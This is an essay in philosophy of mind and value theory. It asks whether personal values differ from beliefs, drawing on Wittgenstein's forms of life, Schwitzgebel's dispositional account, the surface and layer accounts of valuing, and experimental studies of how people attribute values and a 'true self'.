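Wittgenstein wrote about religion in different ways at different times. *We Are All Sick People* (2025) quotes a 1946 note in which he says that "sound doctrines are all useless" and that one has to change one's life. The paper also finds an unresolved tension between late remarks that stress commitment to a system of belief and others that stress love. Some philosophers see him as a leading source of non-cognitivism about religion, roughly the view that religious statements do not describe the world and so are not true or false. Cottingham, in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Religion*, doubts that Wittgenstein held this view. Nordby therefore cannot safely assume that Wittgenstein understood religious belief as a state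 that is neither true nor false, and that personal values could be modelled on it.

### One form of life or many

Interpreters disagree about what a form of life is, and Boncompagni classifies them partly by whether they think there is one or many. If all humans share one form of life, it cannot explain why Ana values living in a small town and her brother does not.

Newton Garver held a view of this kind. Moyal-Sharrock (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*, describes his reading as biological. On this reading, there is one human form of life, which differs from that of dogs or cattle chiefly because human beings can use language. This may help to explain why people can value ways of living at all. But when we report that Ana values living in a small town, we say something about her that is not true of every human being.

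Gordon Baker and Hacker defend a cultural reading, on which different societies and periods have different forms of life. They define a form of life as "a way of living", a pattern of activities and feelings closely tied to the use of language. Nordby needs something like this reading, and it matches his wording. Small-town life might then count as a form of life, or as part of one, and Ana's value would be an attitude to it. But her unmoved neighbour takes part in the same life without valuing it, so saying that Ana values it means more than saying that she belongs to the culture.

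Moyal-Sharrock follows Stanley Cavell and Gertrude Conway in combining the two readings. In her view, all people share the human form of life, which includes speaking. Within it there are many forms of human life, and only some of them include algebra or parliamentary elections. She also insists that no single way of acting is a form of life. Eating bread is part of some forms of life but is not itself one, and the same is presumably true of skiing.

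Martin (2018), in *Language, Form(s) of Life, and Logic*, rejects the biological and cultural readings of "form of life" in favour of a logical and linguistic one. He thinks we cannot make sense of notions such as truth, judgement and meaning, or even understand the difference between a statement and its negation, without eventually bringing in life and its form. On this reading, a form of life is part of what makes it possible to say anything true or false about Ana or her brother, including what they believe, rather than something that she might value and he might not.

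### One person who likes to ski

Nordby explains forms of life as "the interests we have and the activities in which we like to participate". This is a fair description of his own liking for skiing, but it poorly describes what Wittgenstein's builders share, since we aren't told whether they like building. A Norwegian who likes skiing and one who hates it agree about what skiing is and what counts as falling over, and this sort of agreement lets them compare their tastes. Nordby's claim that two people cannot share a personal value makes the mismatch worse, because in section 241 a form of life is something people have in common.

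Wittgenstein sometimes wrote about one person's way of living. *Wittgenstein's religious-philosophical notes of August-December 1937* quotes an entry written in code two weeks after he arrived in Skjolden, Norway. He says that the solution to the problem you see in life is a way of living (*eine Art zu leben*) that makes the problem disappear. If life is problematic, your life does not fit "the form of life" (*die Form des Lebens*), and you have to change your life. He may not have meant the same thing by this phrase as he later meant by *Lebensform*. Still, one person can take up a way of living, as Nordby's personal values require, even though the form of life is something that a person's life can fail to fit.

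People act with unquestioning certainty when, for example, they take it for granted that human beings have bodies. In a passage of *On Certainty* that Moyal-Sharrock quotes, Wittgenstein says he would like to regard this certainty as a form of life, but adds that this is "very badly expressed and probably badly thought as well". She shares his doubts, because such certainties are only parts of a form of life. She also thinks they are non-propositional attitudes, which people show in acting. If she is right, Wittgenstein recognised an attitude whose object is not a proposition, but it was a kind of certainty and not a kind of valuing.

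Nordby can reply that he never identified personal values with forms of life. He says they are "essentially connected", and a value that belongs to one person can depend on something shared. Wittgenstein describes hope this way. A dog can believe that its master is at the door, but only those who have mastered a language can hope, because the manifestations of hope are "modifications of this complicated form of life". According to Hacker, this is because nobody can hope for what she knows to be impossible or inevitable, so a being that hopes must grasp these limits. Two people with the same language can still hope for different things. Similarly, in a society that has leisure and distinguishes skiing for its own sake from skiing to fetch firewood, one person may value skiing and her neighbour may not.

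This is a good answer to the objection that a form of life is shared and a personal value is not, but it does not separate values from beliefs. In the same passage Wittgenstein asks whether the dog can believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow, and he seems to expect the answer no. So some beliefs depend on our form of life as much as hope does.

Wittgenstein gives Nordby more help in a passage that Nordby does not discuss. We could write every statement as a question followed by "yes", as in "Is it raining? Yes!", but this would not show that every statement contains a question. Similarly, even if we can restate "Ana values living in a small town" as "Ana wants it to be the case that she lives in one", it does not follow that the object of her valuing is a proposition. Hacker takes this passage to oppose the idea that every sentence contains something true or false, so that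 an order would really mean "Make it the case that...". The point is a useful warning against relying on paraphrase, but it does not answer Sinhababu, whose argument for propositions is that we need them to explain what people do.

Nordby might also do better to use what Wittgenstein calls patterns of life. Wittgenstein says "grief" describes a pattern that recurs with variations in the weave of our life. If someone's signs of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, we would not recognise the pattern of either. Valuing seems similar. Nobody could repeatedly value living in a small town for one second and be indifferent the next, because valuing it involves, for example, missing it, defending it and making plans around it. Such a pattern can belong to one person, so it matches a personal value more closely than a form of life does. But if believing is also living in a certain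 way, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel claims, patterns of life would not distinguish valuing from believing.

### Before anyone played chess

Raz gives a more developed account of how shared activities affect what people can value. He claims that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did, and chess is a good example. Wittgenstein points out that pushing a piece across a board, even with the thoughts and feelings that go with it, is a chess move only in the circumstances that we call playing a game of chess.

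A woman living before there were any games like chess might happen to slide carved figures across a chequered board exactly as a modern player would in a brilliant queen sacrifice. She would not have sacrificed a queen, because none of her figures would be a queen. She could value the carving, the quiet of the evening or the pleasure of outwitting her neighbours, and people could still value these things once chess existed. But she could not yet play a subtle endgame or admire anyone else's.

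She might still value playing chess, since people can be attached to things that do not exist. If she worked out the rules in her head, she might long to see people use them. But there would be little for her to value beyond a game with those rules. Players would need many years of playing, teaching and arguing to develop different styles and learn to tell a brave attack from a reckless one. On Raz's view, these forms of excellence come into being with the practice, so before it existed she could at most have imagined some of them.

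The words "or once did" matter because, if everyone stopped playing chess tomorrow, a historian could still learn the rules from old books, replay the recorded games and come to love them. Similarly, the Ana who has read about small towns since childhood has never lived in one. Neither has to take part in the practice to value something that depends on it, but other people must have taken part.

Skiing fits Raz's thesis only in part. The excellence of a ski jump depends on a sport with judges and rules of style, but a child who slides down a hill on two planks can enjoy the speed without any of that. Raz allows for this, since he applies the thesis only to some values and makes an exception for simple pleasures of the senses.

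The thesis avoids the main difficulty with "form of life", because a practice such as chess is much narrower than a culture, and people who share it can still value different things. But taking part in a practice is neither sufficient nor necessary for valuing it. One member of a chess club may attend only because her husband drives her there, and another who moved abroad years ago may still play through the club's old games.

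## Whether a value lies in how someone lives or in a state behind it

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, uses "to live a certain way" far more broadly than Nordby uses "way of living", applying it to every attitude, including believing, hoping, loving Tim and hating jazz. On his view, Ana believes that small towns are safe if she tends to leave her back door unlocked, would be surprised to hear of a burglary, readily concludes that the children can walk to school alone, and so on. She values living in a small town if she tends to miss it when she is away, worries about its school and turns down jobs that would take her elsewhere. These tendencies are dispositions to feel and to draw conclusions as well as to act. Someone can have an attitude without having every disposition that goes with it, just as an extravert need not enjoy every party.

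On this view, ways of living do not separate values from beliefs in general. Ana's two attitudes are still easy to tell apart, since someone can believe a town is safe enough to leave her door unlocked and still long to escape it. But that belief is about safety, and beliefs about what is good or important are much harder to separate from valuing.

### Ethan's pickup truck

Schwitzgebel once met a nineteen-year-old neighbour whom he calls Ethan. Ethan had an expensive new pickup truck, but said he had to go to the local community college because he couldn't afford a four-year college. Schwitzgebel did not ask him whether the truck or his education mattered more, but he invites us to suppose that Ethan generally acted, felt and thought like someone who put the truck first. We could then say that Ethan valued the truck over his education, that he wanted it more, or that he believed it was more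 important. Schwitzgebel argues that roughly the same facts about Ethan make all three statements true.

The three descriptions differ in emphasis. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, compares desiring and valuing to being brave and being courageous. "Courageous" sounds slightly more moral, but nobody supposes that a person has separate states of bravery and courage. Similarly, "valuing" suggests something more lasting and considered than "desiring", so it would be odd to say that a dieter values eating a piece of cake.

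Ethan's case suits this view well because it involves a choice between two things he could spend his own money on. Someone who values the truck more will spend the money on it, and so will someone who believes it is more important for him to have, unless he is weak-willed. Without such a choice, the pattern of valuing something is less like the pattern of believing it valuable. Someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but is unmoved by them will recommend them to others and would object if a library threw them out, but she won't look forward to reading them. Schwitzgebel allows that believing something good and desiring it can occur separately, but thinks this takes "an unusual psychological wedge". In the case of the sagas, an ordinary shortage of time and interest is enough.

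### The parent and the two strangers

Readers of Schwitzgebel's original post about Ethan raised other difficulties. One imagined having to choose between saving two eight-year-old strangers from drowning and his own eight-year-old daughter. He believed it would be better, other things being equal, for the two strangers to survive, but he preferred that his daughter survive. Schwitzgebel answered that "better" has several senses. He conceded the point for "better" from an impartial point of view, but suggested that the example has less force in a less objective, and probably more central, sense of the word.

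If the less objective sense is "better by the lights of what I care about", the answer preserves the overlap, since the father does believe that his daughter's rescue would be better. But this belief is then close to a report of his preference. His impartial belief is still a real belief about value, and it does not match what he values most. So the challenge is strong for beliefs about what matters to oneself but weak for beliefs about what matters from everyone's point of view. Nordby's personal values, such as his liking for skiing, are closer to beliefs about what matters to oneself.

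Another reader pointed out that people can acquire beliefs before they have any use for them, and that evidence can remove beliefs more or less one at a time. Schwitzgebel replied that anyone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and that the mind surely doesn't store each of these beliefs separately. This is good reason to doubt that beliefs are separate items, but beliefs and values still respond differently to evidence, as Na'aman's example of the Bach toccata illustrates.

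A dispositionalist can include this difference in the patterns. Being ready to change one's mind in response to expert opinion or new figures is itself a disposition, and it belongs more to believing something good than to valuing it. The two attitudes may then overlap a great deal while a person has both, but begin and end in different ways. That difference would be real, though one of degree.

One reader also objected that the whole argument depends on an unorthodox theory of attitudes. If beliefs and desires are distinct inner states that each contribute to behaviour in their own way, the lines between them are clear, however similar the resulting lives may look. Schwitzgebel agreed, and considered the blurring of those lines a point in favour of his theory.

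### Two accounts of valuing

Marcel Jahn and Lukas Beck, who work on philosophy and economics in Berlin, separate these two ways of thinking about valuing. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, define them roughly as follows, where φ is anything a person might value, such as a partnership, a forest or a walk in the park:

Surface-account: to value φ is to have enough of the dispositions that are characteristic of valuing φ.

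Layer-account: to value φ is to be in a certain mental state that represents φ as valuable.

On the surface account, a person has a disposition if he will, or is likely to, respond in a certain way when certain conditions hold. Someone who values a romantic partnership is willing to compromise his career for it, feels his partner's successes and failures, and gives her needs special weight when he decides what to do. He can lack a few of these dispositions and still value the partnership. He may fail to value it if he lacks too many of them, has no emotional dispositions at all, or has only dispositions so weak that he rarely acts on them.

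A supporter of the layer-account can agree that people who value things usually have such dispositions, but on this account the dispositions are effects and evidence of valuing, as a fever is of an infection. The state behind them may be cognitive, as in Smith's old view that valuing something is believing it valuable, or conative, as in Lewis's view that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Someone can therefore hold a layer-account and agree with Nordby that values are not beliefs.

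Each account can attribute a value where the other does not. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who readily trade two ounces of gold for one ounce of molybdenum, feel what they call the pleasure of success when they do, and picture the praise they will receive at home. We know nothing else about what goes on inside them. Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary people would still say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold, and he agrees. On a layer-account, we would have strong evidence that they do, but we could be wrong, because their minds might contain no suitable representation.

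### Barak and Abby

Jahn and Beck's main example raises the opposite possibility, that the state remains after the dispositions are gone. Barak is a devoted partner to Abby. Then he has trouble at work, loses touch with his closest friends and develops health problems. He begins to forget Abby's needs and to care less about what happens to her, and sometimes he can't find the strength to work through their disagreements. When they talk about it, he tells her he still values their partnership. Later he becomes severely depressed and loses almost all the dispositions that go with valuing a partnership, but he still sincerely says that he values it when asked.

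| Stage | Surface-account | Layer-account |
|---|---|---|
| Barak has all the usual dispositions | He values the partnership, because he has them | He values it, because of a state for which the dispositions are evidence |
| He has lost several of them, but talks with Abby and still tries | Unclear; it depends on how many he needs and on whether valuing comes in degrees | He most likely values it; his words and his remaining efforts are both evidence |
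| He is severely depressed and has lost nearly all of them | He does not value it | He may well still value it, and his sincere statement is the evidence |

The layer-account leaves open whether Barak still values the partnership at the last stage. On this account he does only if the right state has survived, and the only evidence for that is what he says. Jahn and Beck note that many philosophers accept a sincere statement as sufficient evidence of a belief. But Barak could, without realizing it, be remembering what he used to feel or saying what he thinks a decent partner should say. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of thought a "wraith" of an attitude, because it feels sincere but comes with hardly any of the usual dispositions. Statements can also mislead in the other direction, as when Kubala's Rafael denies that football is worth anything while planning his week around it. A layer theorist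 who believes Barak but not Rafael needs a reason to treat them differently.

### Whether depression only hides his dispositions

An obvious objection is that Barak still has his dispositions. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. Philosophers say that the padding *masks* its fragility. Perhaps depression masks Barak's dispositions in the same way. If a drug ended his depression and all his old concern for Abby came back, it would be natural to say that the concern had been there all along. Both accounts could then agree that he valued the partnership throughout.

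Jahn and Beck reply by distinguishing the disposition to give weight to Abby's needs from the disposition to do so *when not depressed*. Barak has only the second, and they treat the first as essential to valuing a partnership. They admit that supporters of the surface-account could disagree about which one matters. They add that their distinction doesn't depend on depression, since life might instead have broken Barak so badly that he has few of the dispositions left.

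Their reply fits awkwardly with the views of Schwitzgebel, whom they expect to be sympathetic to the surface-account. He holds that a person can be disposed to read her colleagues' remarks charitably even if she usually doesn't, provided something abnormal, such as tiredness or a bad mood, excuses the failures. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), he allows that an opposing force can dependably block a disposition. His example was imaginary people who never show pain but would still respond to it inwardly. Barak retains less than they do, because his emotional responses have faded and Abby's needs no longer carry special weight in his thinking. But if severe depression is an abnormal condition that excuses all of this, Schwitzgebel could say that Barak still values his partnership.

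Allowing such excuses creates a risk for the surface-account. If "he would care about her if he were not depressed" is enough for valuing, it is unclear why "she would love small-town life if she moved there" is not. Yet the Ana who has never thought about small towns does not yet value living in one. Barak would be returning to an attitude he had before, while this Ana would be acquiring a new one, but a pure surface-account uses only present dispositions and so cannot appeal to the past. It needs some other way to tell a hidden disposition from a disposition to acquire one, such as how quickly and reliably the response would appear. A layer theorist can explain the difference more simply by saying that something in Barak has survived and nothing corresponding to it yet exists in Ana, though it is an open question whether anything has survived in him.

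### What each side wants the concept for

Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts, but they expect the argument to resemble an existing one about belief. A standard example in that argument is a teacher who sincerely says that girls and boys can be equally good at mathematics, but who consistently underestimates the girls and has to force herself to praise them. Schwitzgebel would say that she partly believes what she says, and that once we have described her dispositions there is nothing more to report. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, want an explanation of such mixed dispositions. They propose that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. The teacher's egalitarian belief would guide what she says and plans, while a sexist belief stored elsewhere would guide her quick reactions in class.

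Jahn and Beck think that the two sides want different things from the concept of belief, and that the same will be true of valuing. A layer-account could give deeper explanations, because it places valuing among the causes of what people do. With a surface-account, we know what to expect from people when it matters. It also encourages them to examine themselves, since a man who says he values his marriage has to check how he treats his wife. Schwitzgebel, who cares a great deal about this, complains in his 2012 paper that if we let people's sincere opinions settle what their attitudes are, we encourage "noxiously comfortable self-portraits".

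Barak's case suggests that each view has practical advantages. Abby can tell from his present dispositions whether he will remember her birthday this month. But to decide whether to wait for him to recover, she needs to know whether anything remains that could bring his concern back. Self-examination could also mislead him. A man who concludes during a depression that he no longer values his partner might leave her and regret it when he is well.

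Jahn and Beck point out a further complication that has no parallel for belief. Suppose someone adopts the surface-account because she values self-examination. When she applies the account to herself, she may find that she rarely examines herself and gets annoyed when others suggest it. On that account, she doesn't value self-examination, so she has lost her reason for adopting the account.

A layer-account also makes a claim about how minds work, so the choice is not only practical. Schwitzgebel (2025) doubts such claims. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, he describes Cynthia, who has a few bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge. She seems to believe that there is beer in the fridge, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, that there are fewer than a hundred bottles, and countless similar things. Representationalists, who identify a belief with a stored representation,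 usually say that the mind stores only a few of these beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. Schwitzgebel objects that nothing in ordinary life or cognitive science marks a sharp line between the stored beliefs and the derived ones.

Ana values living in a small town, living among people who know her, and living where she can walk to the river, but it is hard to say whether one state lies behind this, or three, or a dozen. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such questions about belief are empirical, since people should take longer to judge something they have to infer than something they have stored. Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could separate the effect of inference from other sources of delay, such as the difficulty of the sentence. For valuing, it is also unclear what task an experimenter should time.

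A surface theorist can accept that there are representations underneath. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, says that a stored representation might explain why someone acts and reacts as a believer does, but that she would still count as a believer because of her dispositions. He also poses a dilemma for representationalists. If they count anyone with the right dispositions as having the right representation, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they say something more specific about how the mind stores representations, they risk being wrong. Of these two versions, only the more specific one can support the claim that Barak still values his partnership, because a representation that consisted in having the dispositions would have disappeared along with them. Anyone who makes that claim without relying on masking is therefore assuming something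 about how his mind is built, and may be wrong.

### Whether philosophers of value have talked past one another

Jahn and Beck divide philosophers who analyse valuing into two camps. Watson, Lewis and the earlier Smith identify valuing with a particular attitude, such as a judgement, a belief or a second-order desire. Scheffler and others who follow him describe it as a combination of several features. Scheffler criticises the first camp for leaving out emotional vulnerability, and blames the omission on "the temptations of bad theory".

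Jahn and Beck think this criticism can fail. Smith could agree that people who value things are emotionally vulnerable, but say that the vulnerability is an effect of valuing and not part of it. Or he could adopt a dispositional view of belief and make the vulnerability part of believing something valuable, which would give him a surface-account close to Scheffler's. In either case, the apparent dispute about emotions becomes one about whether valuing is a pattern or a state behind the pattern.

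Scheffler's position is also ambiguous. He says that valuing "involves" his four conditions, which could mean that it consists in them or only that they usually accompany it. He would let readers who don't share some of his other views drop the belief condition as redundant. The three remaining conditions concern dispositions, which suggests a surface-account. But he also says that even believing something valuable may bring some emotional vulnerability. If that belief is a representation that causes the other features, he could hold a layer-account.

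This diagnosis is convincing about Scheffler's complaint as he states it, but the older disagreement remains. If valuing is a state that represents something as valuable, and the saga admirer's belief is such a state, then she values the sagas, which seems wrong. Calling emotional vulnerability a mere effect of valuing does not help, because she has the supposed cause without the effect, and nothing like depression explains why the effect is missing. A layer theorist has to identify valuing with a different state. The sagas therefore still count against Smith's old view, even if Jahn and Beck are right about the two accounts.

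### How this bears on the object of a value

Valuing may be a pattern in how someone lives or a state behind that pattern. Whether its object is a proposition or an activity is a separate question, so the answers can combine in four ways.

| | The object is a proposition | The object is an activity |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-account | Ana lives like someone who wants it to be the case that she lives in a small town | Ana lives like someone who values living in a small town |
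| Layer-account | Ana has a state that represents it as true, or as desirable, *that* she has a certain kind of life | Ana has a state that represents living in a small town, and this state plays the role of valuing |

On the surface-account, the difference between the two columns may be slight. The two patterns for Ana contain almost the same dispositions, and Schwitzgebel, who includes attitudes to people and things in his theory from the start, does not need a separate kind of object for each. The difference matters more on a layer-account, because the state must have some definite content.

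Jahn and Beck's definition allows values to be conative states, so it may not require them to be attitudes to propositions. Representing small-town life *as valuable* looks like representing *that* it is valuable, but a desire need not contain the thought that its object is desirable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference between believing something and desiring it as a difference in the person's relation to the same representation. An objectualist can use this idea to say that Ana's state represents only the activity of living in a small town, and that her relation to this representation makes it a case of valuing rather than fearing or merely imagining. On the resulting layer-account, a value is neither a belief nor an attitude to a proposition.

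This view agrees with Nordby on both of those points, but he cannot accept it. He says that a personal value "does not involve a representation of the world", while every layer-account identifies valuing with a representational state. He also writes that personal values "do not have a pure inner existence", and that what people do is as important to them as anything within. These remarks bring him closer to the surface-account.

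However, the surface-account does not support his claim about representation either. It leaves open whether representations produce the dispositions, and some of the dispositions themselves involve representing things. Ana, for example, is disposed to picture the river when she is in the capital.

The surface-account also doesn't make a value a relation to the environment, since Ana keeps her dispositions when she moves. Nordby says that anyone who destroys the basis of a group's existence has "quite literally" undermined the group's personal values. On the surface-account, the members of such a group might go on valuing their old way of living for many years, and their valuing would consist partly in grieving for it and trying to restore it. This seems to describe such people better, and it explains more clearly why the loss harms them.

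The surface-account also brings back Schwitzgebel's challenge. If values and beliefs are both patterns in how people live, then valuing small-town life and believing it the best life for oneself are nearly the same pattern, and the radical difference Nordby wants between them becomes a matter of emphasis. A layer-account can distinguish them much more sharply, because valuing could be a different state from any belief, or a different relation to the same representation. To use it, Nordby would have to accept that Ana represents the life she values.

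## What experiments and surveys show about attributing values

Philosophers who argue about valuing often rely on what people would naturally say about what a conflicted person such as Huckleberry Finn values. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder asked non-philosophers about such cases and reported in *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009) that the answers depend partly on whether respondents themselves think well of the thing in question.

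### George and Susan

In one of their stories, George lives in a culture where most people are extremely racist. He agrees with them, and thinks he ought to advance the interests of his own race at the expense of others. Yet he sometimes feels a pull in the opposite direction, and when he acts on it he fosters racial equality. He wishes he could stop feeling this pull. In the other story, George lives among people who believe in racial equality and thinks they are right, but he sometimes gives in to a pull towards racial discrimination, which he also wishes he didn't feel.

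In both stories George disapproves of his urge and would rather not have it. So on both Smith's former account and Lewis's, he doesn't value what the urge draws him towards. Knobe and Roedder's participants tended to agree that the George who is drawn to discrimination doesn't value it, but tended to say that the George who lives among racists does value racial equality.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) repeated this study with 54 undergraduates, who each read one story. The students rated whether George (called Jim in this version) "actually values" racial equality or discrimination despite his conscious beliefs, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The mean was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The students fairly clearly rejected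 the claim that he valued discrimination, but they only leaned towards agreeing that he valued equality, since 4.41 is not far from the midpoint of 5.

The two stories differ in whether George lives among racists or egalitarians, as well as in the moral worth of his urge. Another of Knobe and Roedder's studies, described in *Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen 2006), a commentary on a draft of their paper, gave the same story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. In the story, Susan had a religious upbringing but became an atheist at college. She now thinks premarital sex is acceptable and wants to sleep with her future husband, but she still feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. The Mormons thought it good to refrain from premarital sex and said that Susan valued refraining. The park-goers thought refraining was neutral and did not attribute that value to her.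 This is better evidence that people's own moral views affect which values they attribute to others, although the two groups presumably also differed in how many people like Susan they had met.

### Whether goodness is part of the concept

Knobe and Roedder suggest that several psychological features count towards valuing something, including believing that it is good, being motivated to promote it, feeling guilty after failing to promote it, and wanting to desire it. None of these is necessary or sufficient. Knobe and Roedder also include a non-psychological feature, whether the thing "truly is morally good", which acts roughly as a tie-breaker when the psychological features conflict.

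If goodness is part of the concept of valuing, then saying that someone values something is not only a report about that person. Suppose a Mormon and a park-goer agree about every thought and feeling Susan has but disagree about whether she values waiting until marriage. If the concept is descriptive, at least one of them has misapplied it. If it includes goodness, they may be disagreeing about premarital sex, and no further fact about Susan would settle the matter. Similarly, Ana's brother could know all about her attachment to small-town life and still have grounds to deny that she values it, because he thinks such a life is morally bad.

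Kauppinen accepts the weaker claim that people who value something themselves are quicker to attribute that value to others on the same evidence. The experiments support this claim, but it implies nothing about the truth conditions of such attributions. A birdwatcher who longs to see an eagle may be too quick to call a distant speck an eagle, but her longing is not part of what makes something an eagle.

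Even the stronger claim might matter little for what Nordby calls personal values. Kauppinen points out that "valuing" in these studies means something like a moral attitude behind a judgement about what one ought to do. He can value an evening alone at home without thinking that he ought to spend it that way, and valuing skiing or small-town life is usually more like that. George and Susan are also both in conflict with themselves, whereas people readily attribute appalling values to Hitler, whose attitudes are hard to interpret more charitably.

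### Charity or bias

Kauppinen explains the results by the principle of charity, which he takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. We try to interpret other people as being consistent, believing what is true and loving what is good. We also don't attribute attitudes one at a time, so when we hear about George we fill in much that the story omits. We imagine that the George who lives among racists has met people of other races, has felt sympathy for them, and has begun to doubt what his neighbours taught him, so his urge looks like the start of a change of mind. We find it much harder to imagine how experience could have taught the other George that discrimination is right, so we treat his urge as a glitch that has little to do with his friendships, his plans or his vote.

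The same process can explain the disagreement about Susan. The Mormons may imagine that friends and professors talked her into her new opinions, while the park-goers may imagine that her guilt is left over from childhood. Each group then answers based on the psychology it has imagined, so the truth conditions of value attributions can remain descriptive.

Kauppinen proposed a test in which researchers also ask participants whether George probably feels bad when he sees someone of any race in serious pain, or whether he probably doubts his own moral beliefs. If charity explains the pattern, people who say yes should be more likely to say that he values equality. Kauppinen thought interviews would work better than fixed questions, because different people may fill in the story differently.

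Part of Kauppinen's argument depends on George feeling guilty when he acts on his own principles, a detail in the draft Kauppinen read. He found this guilt almost unintelligible in the egalitarian George. The later version that Newman and colleagues used doesn't mention guilt, yet the gap remained. An explanation based on charity would therefore have to rely on the pull and whatever else people imagine.

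In 2008, Chad Gonnerman followed up the original experiments by studying how people attribute desires and moral beliefs. He argued that his results undermine the claim that moral goodness is a feature of the concept of valuing, and he tentatively traced the pattern to biases in how we infer other people's mental states. Desire and belief are useful comparisons because few philosophers think goodness is part of either concept. If something other than the concept of valuing distorts our view of conflicted people, it should affect attributions of desire and belief too.

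Kauppinen and Gonnerman both treat the concept of valuing as descriptive, but they differ on how far to trust the participants. Kauppinen thinks charity is usually a good guide to what others value, since most people have basic moral knowledge. But if a bias is responsible for the participants' judgments, they may be wrong about what George values.

Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, used Google to collect passages containing phrases such as "she values x" or "she thinks x is good". Two raters judged whether each writer seemed to regard x as good. The writer seemed to in 93 per cent of the "values" passages but only 40 per cent of the "thinks good" passages. This difference is evidence against a very general bias towards finding good attitudes in other people, which should have affected both phrases. It also suggests that ordinary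 writers do not treat valuing something and believing it good as the same state.

However, writers also choose words for what they hint at. Someone who approves of prayer will seldom write "she thinks prayer is good", because "thinks" hints at doubt. "Values" may similarly hint at approval without requiring it. Kauppinen considered this explanation of the original results but rejected it, because a speaker can cancel a hint. He made an easily testable prediction that the gap would remain even if researchers first reminded participants that Hitler valued terrible things.

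Moral judgements affect how people use many other psychological words. *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* describes a well-known experiment in which the chairman of a company approves a programme for profit and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. If the programme harms the environment, most people say that he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps, most say that he helped unintentionally. Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand one another, and do not merely interfere with those abilities.

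This makes the findings about valuing look less like an isolated oddity, but the two effects are opposite. People are more likely to call an outcome intentional if it is bad, and more likely to say that someone values a thing if it is good. A wish to blame people might explain the first effect, although Knobe reports experimental evidence against this. It could not explain the second, because people who wanted to blame George would have good reason to say that he values discrimination.

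### The true self

Newman and colleagues propose that people count an attitude as one of George's values if they think it belongs to his "true self", the person he is deep down. They also propose that people generally assume the true self is good. The students in their study therefore rated both whether George valued equality or discrimination and what was drawing him towards it.

| Statement about George (1 = strongly agree, 9 = strongly disagree) | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
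|---|---|---|
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The ratings of George's feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories, so the students did not simply doubt that the racist George believed what he said. Newman and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference can be explained by another. Of the three additional ratings, only those of the true self accounted for a significant part of the gap in valuing. That part was estimated at between 0.12 and 1.64 points of the total gap of 2.22, so something else probably contributed too.

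The analysis cannot show which judgement came first. The students answered the question about valuing before the one about the true self, and may have chosen the second answer to match the first. They may also have taken "actually values" and "is drawn by his true self" to mean much the same thing.

Newman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled what people believed about the true self. They told 570 adults about a man called John, describing him to some as fundamentally evil and to others as fundamentally good. Each participant then read a story about valuing, happiness, weakness of will or blame. In the valuing story, John gave in to an unwanted pull towards discrimination. If the theory is right, people should be more likely to say he values discrimination when they think he is evil deep down.

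Across the four topics combined, the description of John had a significant effect in the predicted direction. For valuing alone, the effect was only a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with about half a standard deviation for happiness. If the groups were of similar size, about 140 people answered the valuing question, which is too few to distinguish such a small effect from none. Newman and colleagues suggest that participants may still have seen some good in the evil John. They may be right, but the result provides little direct evidence that beliefs about the true self *cause* judgements about valuing.

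There is much better evidence that people think of the true self as good. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) used 803 American participants to repeat two experiments by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe. Participants read about people who had changed, and rated on a nine-point scale how true each person now was to the deepest part of themselves. The mean rating was 6.81 for changes for the better and 5.23 for the worse. Participants also gave higher ratings to changes that matched their own politics. Liberals gave mean ratings of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction and 4.89 to changes in a conservative one, while conservatives gave 5.57 and 6.63.

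The pattern had exceptions. When the person who changed was a boss, more participants attributed a change for the worse to the true self (233) than a change for the better (180). Lee and Feldman did not ask what anyone valued, so they tested only the first half of the explanation.

Kauppinen could accept all of these results. He had already written in 2006 that, as people see it, George's attitudes towards the good are "more deeply anchored" in his true self. The experiments do not show whether people take the true self to be a part of someone's psychology that they merely expect to be good, or whether being good is part of what they mean by "true self". In the first case, a value ascription still describes the person, while in the second, whether it is true depends partly on a moral evaluation.

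### How questionnaires define values

Psychologists who survey people's values usually start from a definition, and they are more interested in the noun "values" than in the verb "to value". Kauppinen notes that he values his parents, but they are not among his values. He thinks this difference between the noun and the verb confused some participants in Malle and Edmondson's *What are values?*, a study of the everyday concept.

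In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), Milton Rokeach influentially defined a value as an enduring belief that a certain way of acting or end-state of existence is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is now the most widely used, described values as beliefs about desirable goals that apply across situations, guide choices and differ in importance. He added that these beliefs are closely tied to feeling. Someone who values independence, for example, becomes upset when it is threatened.

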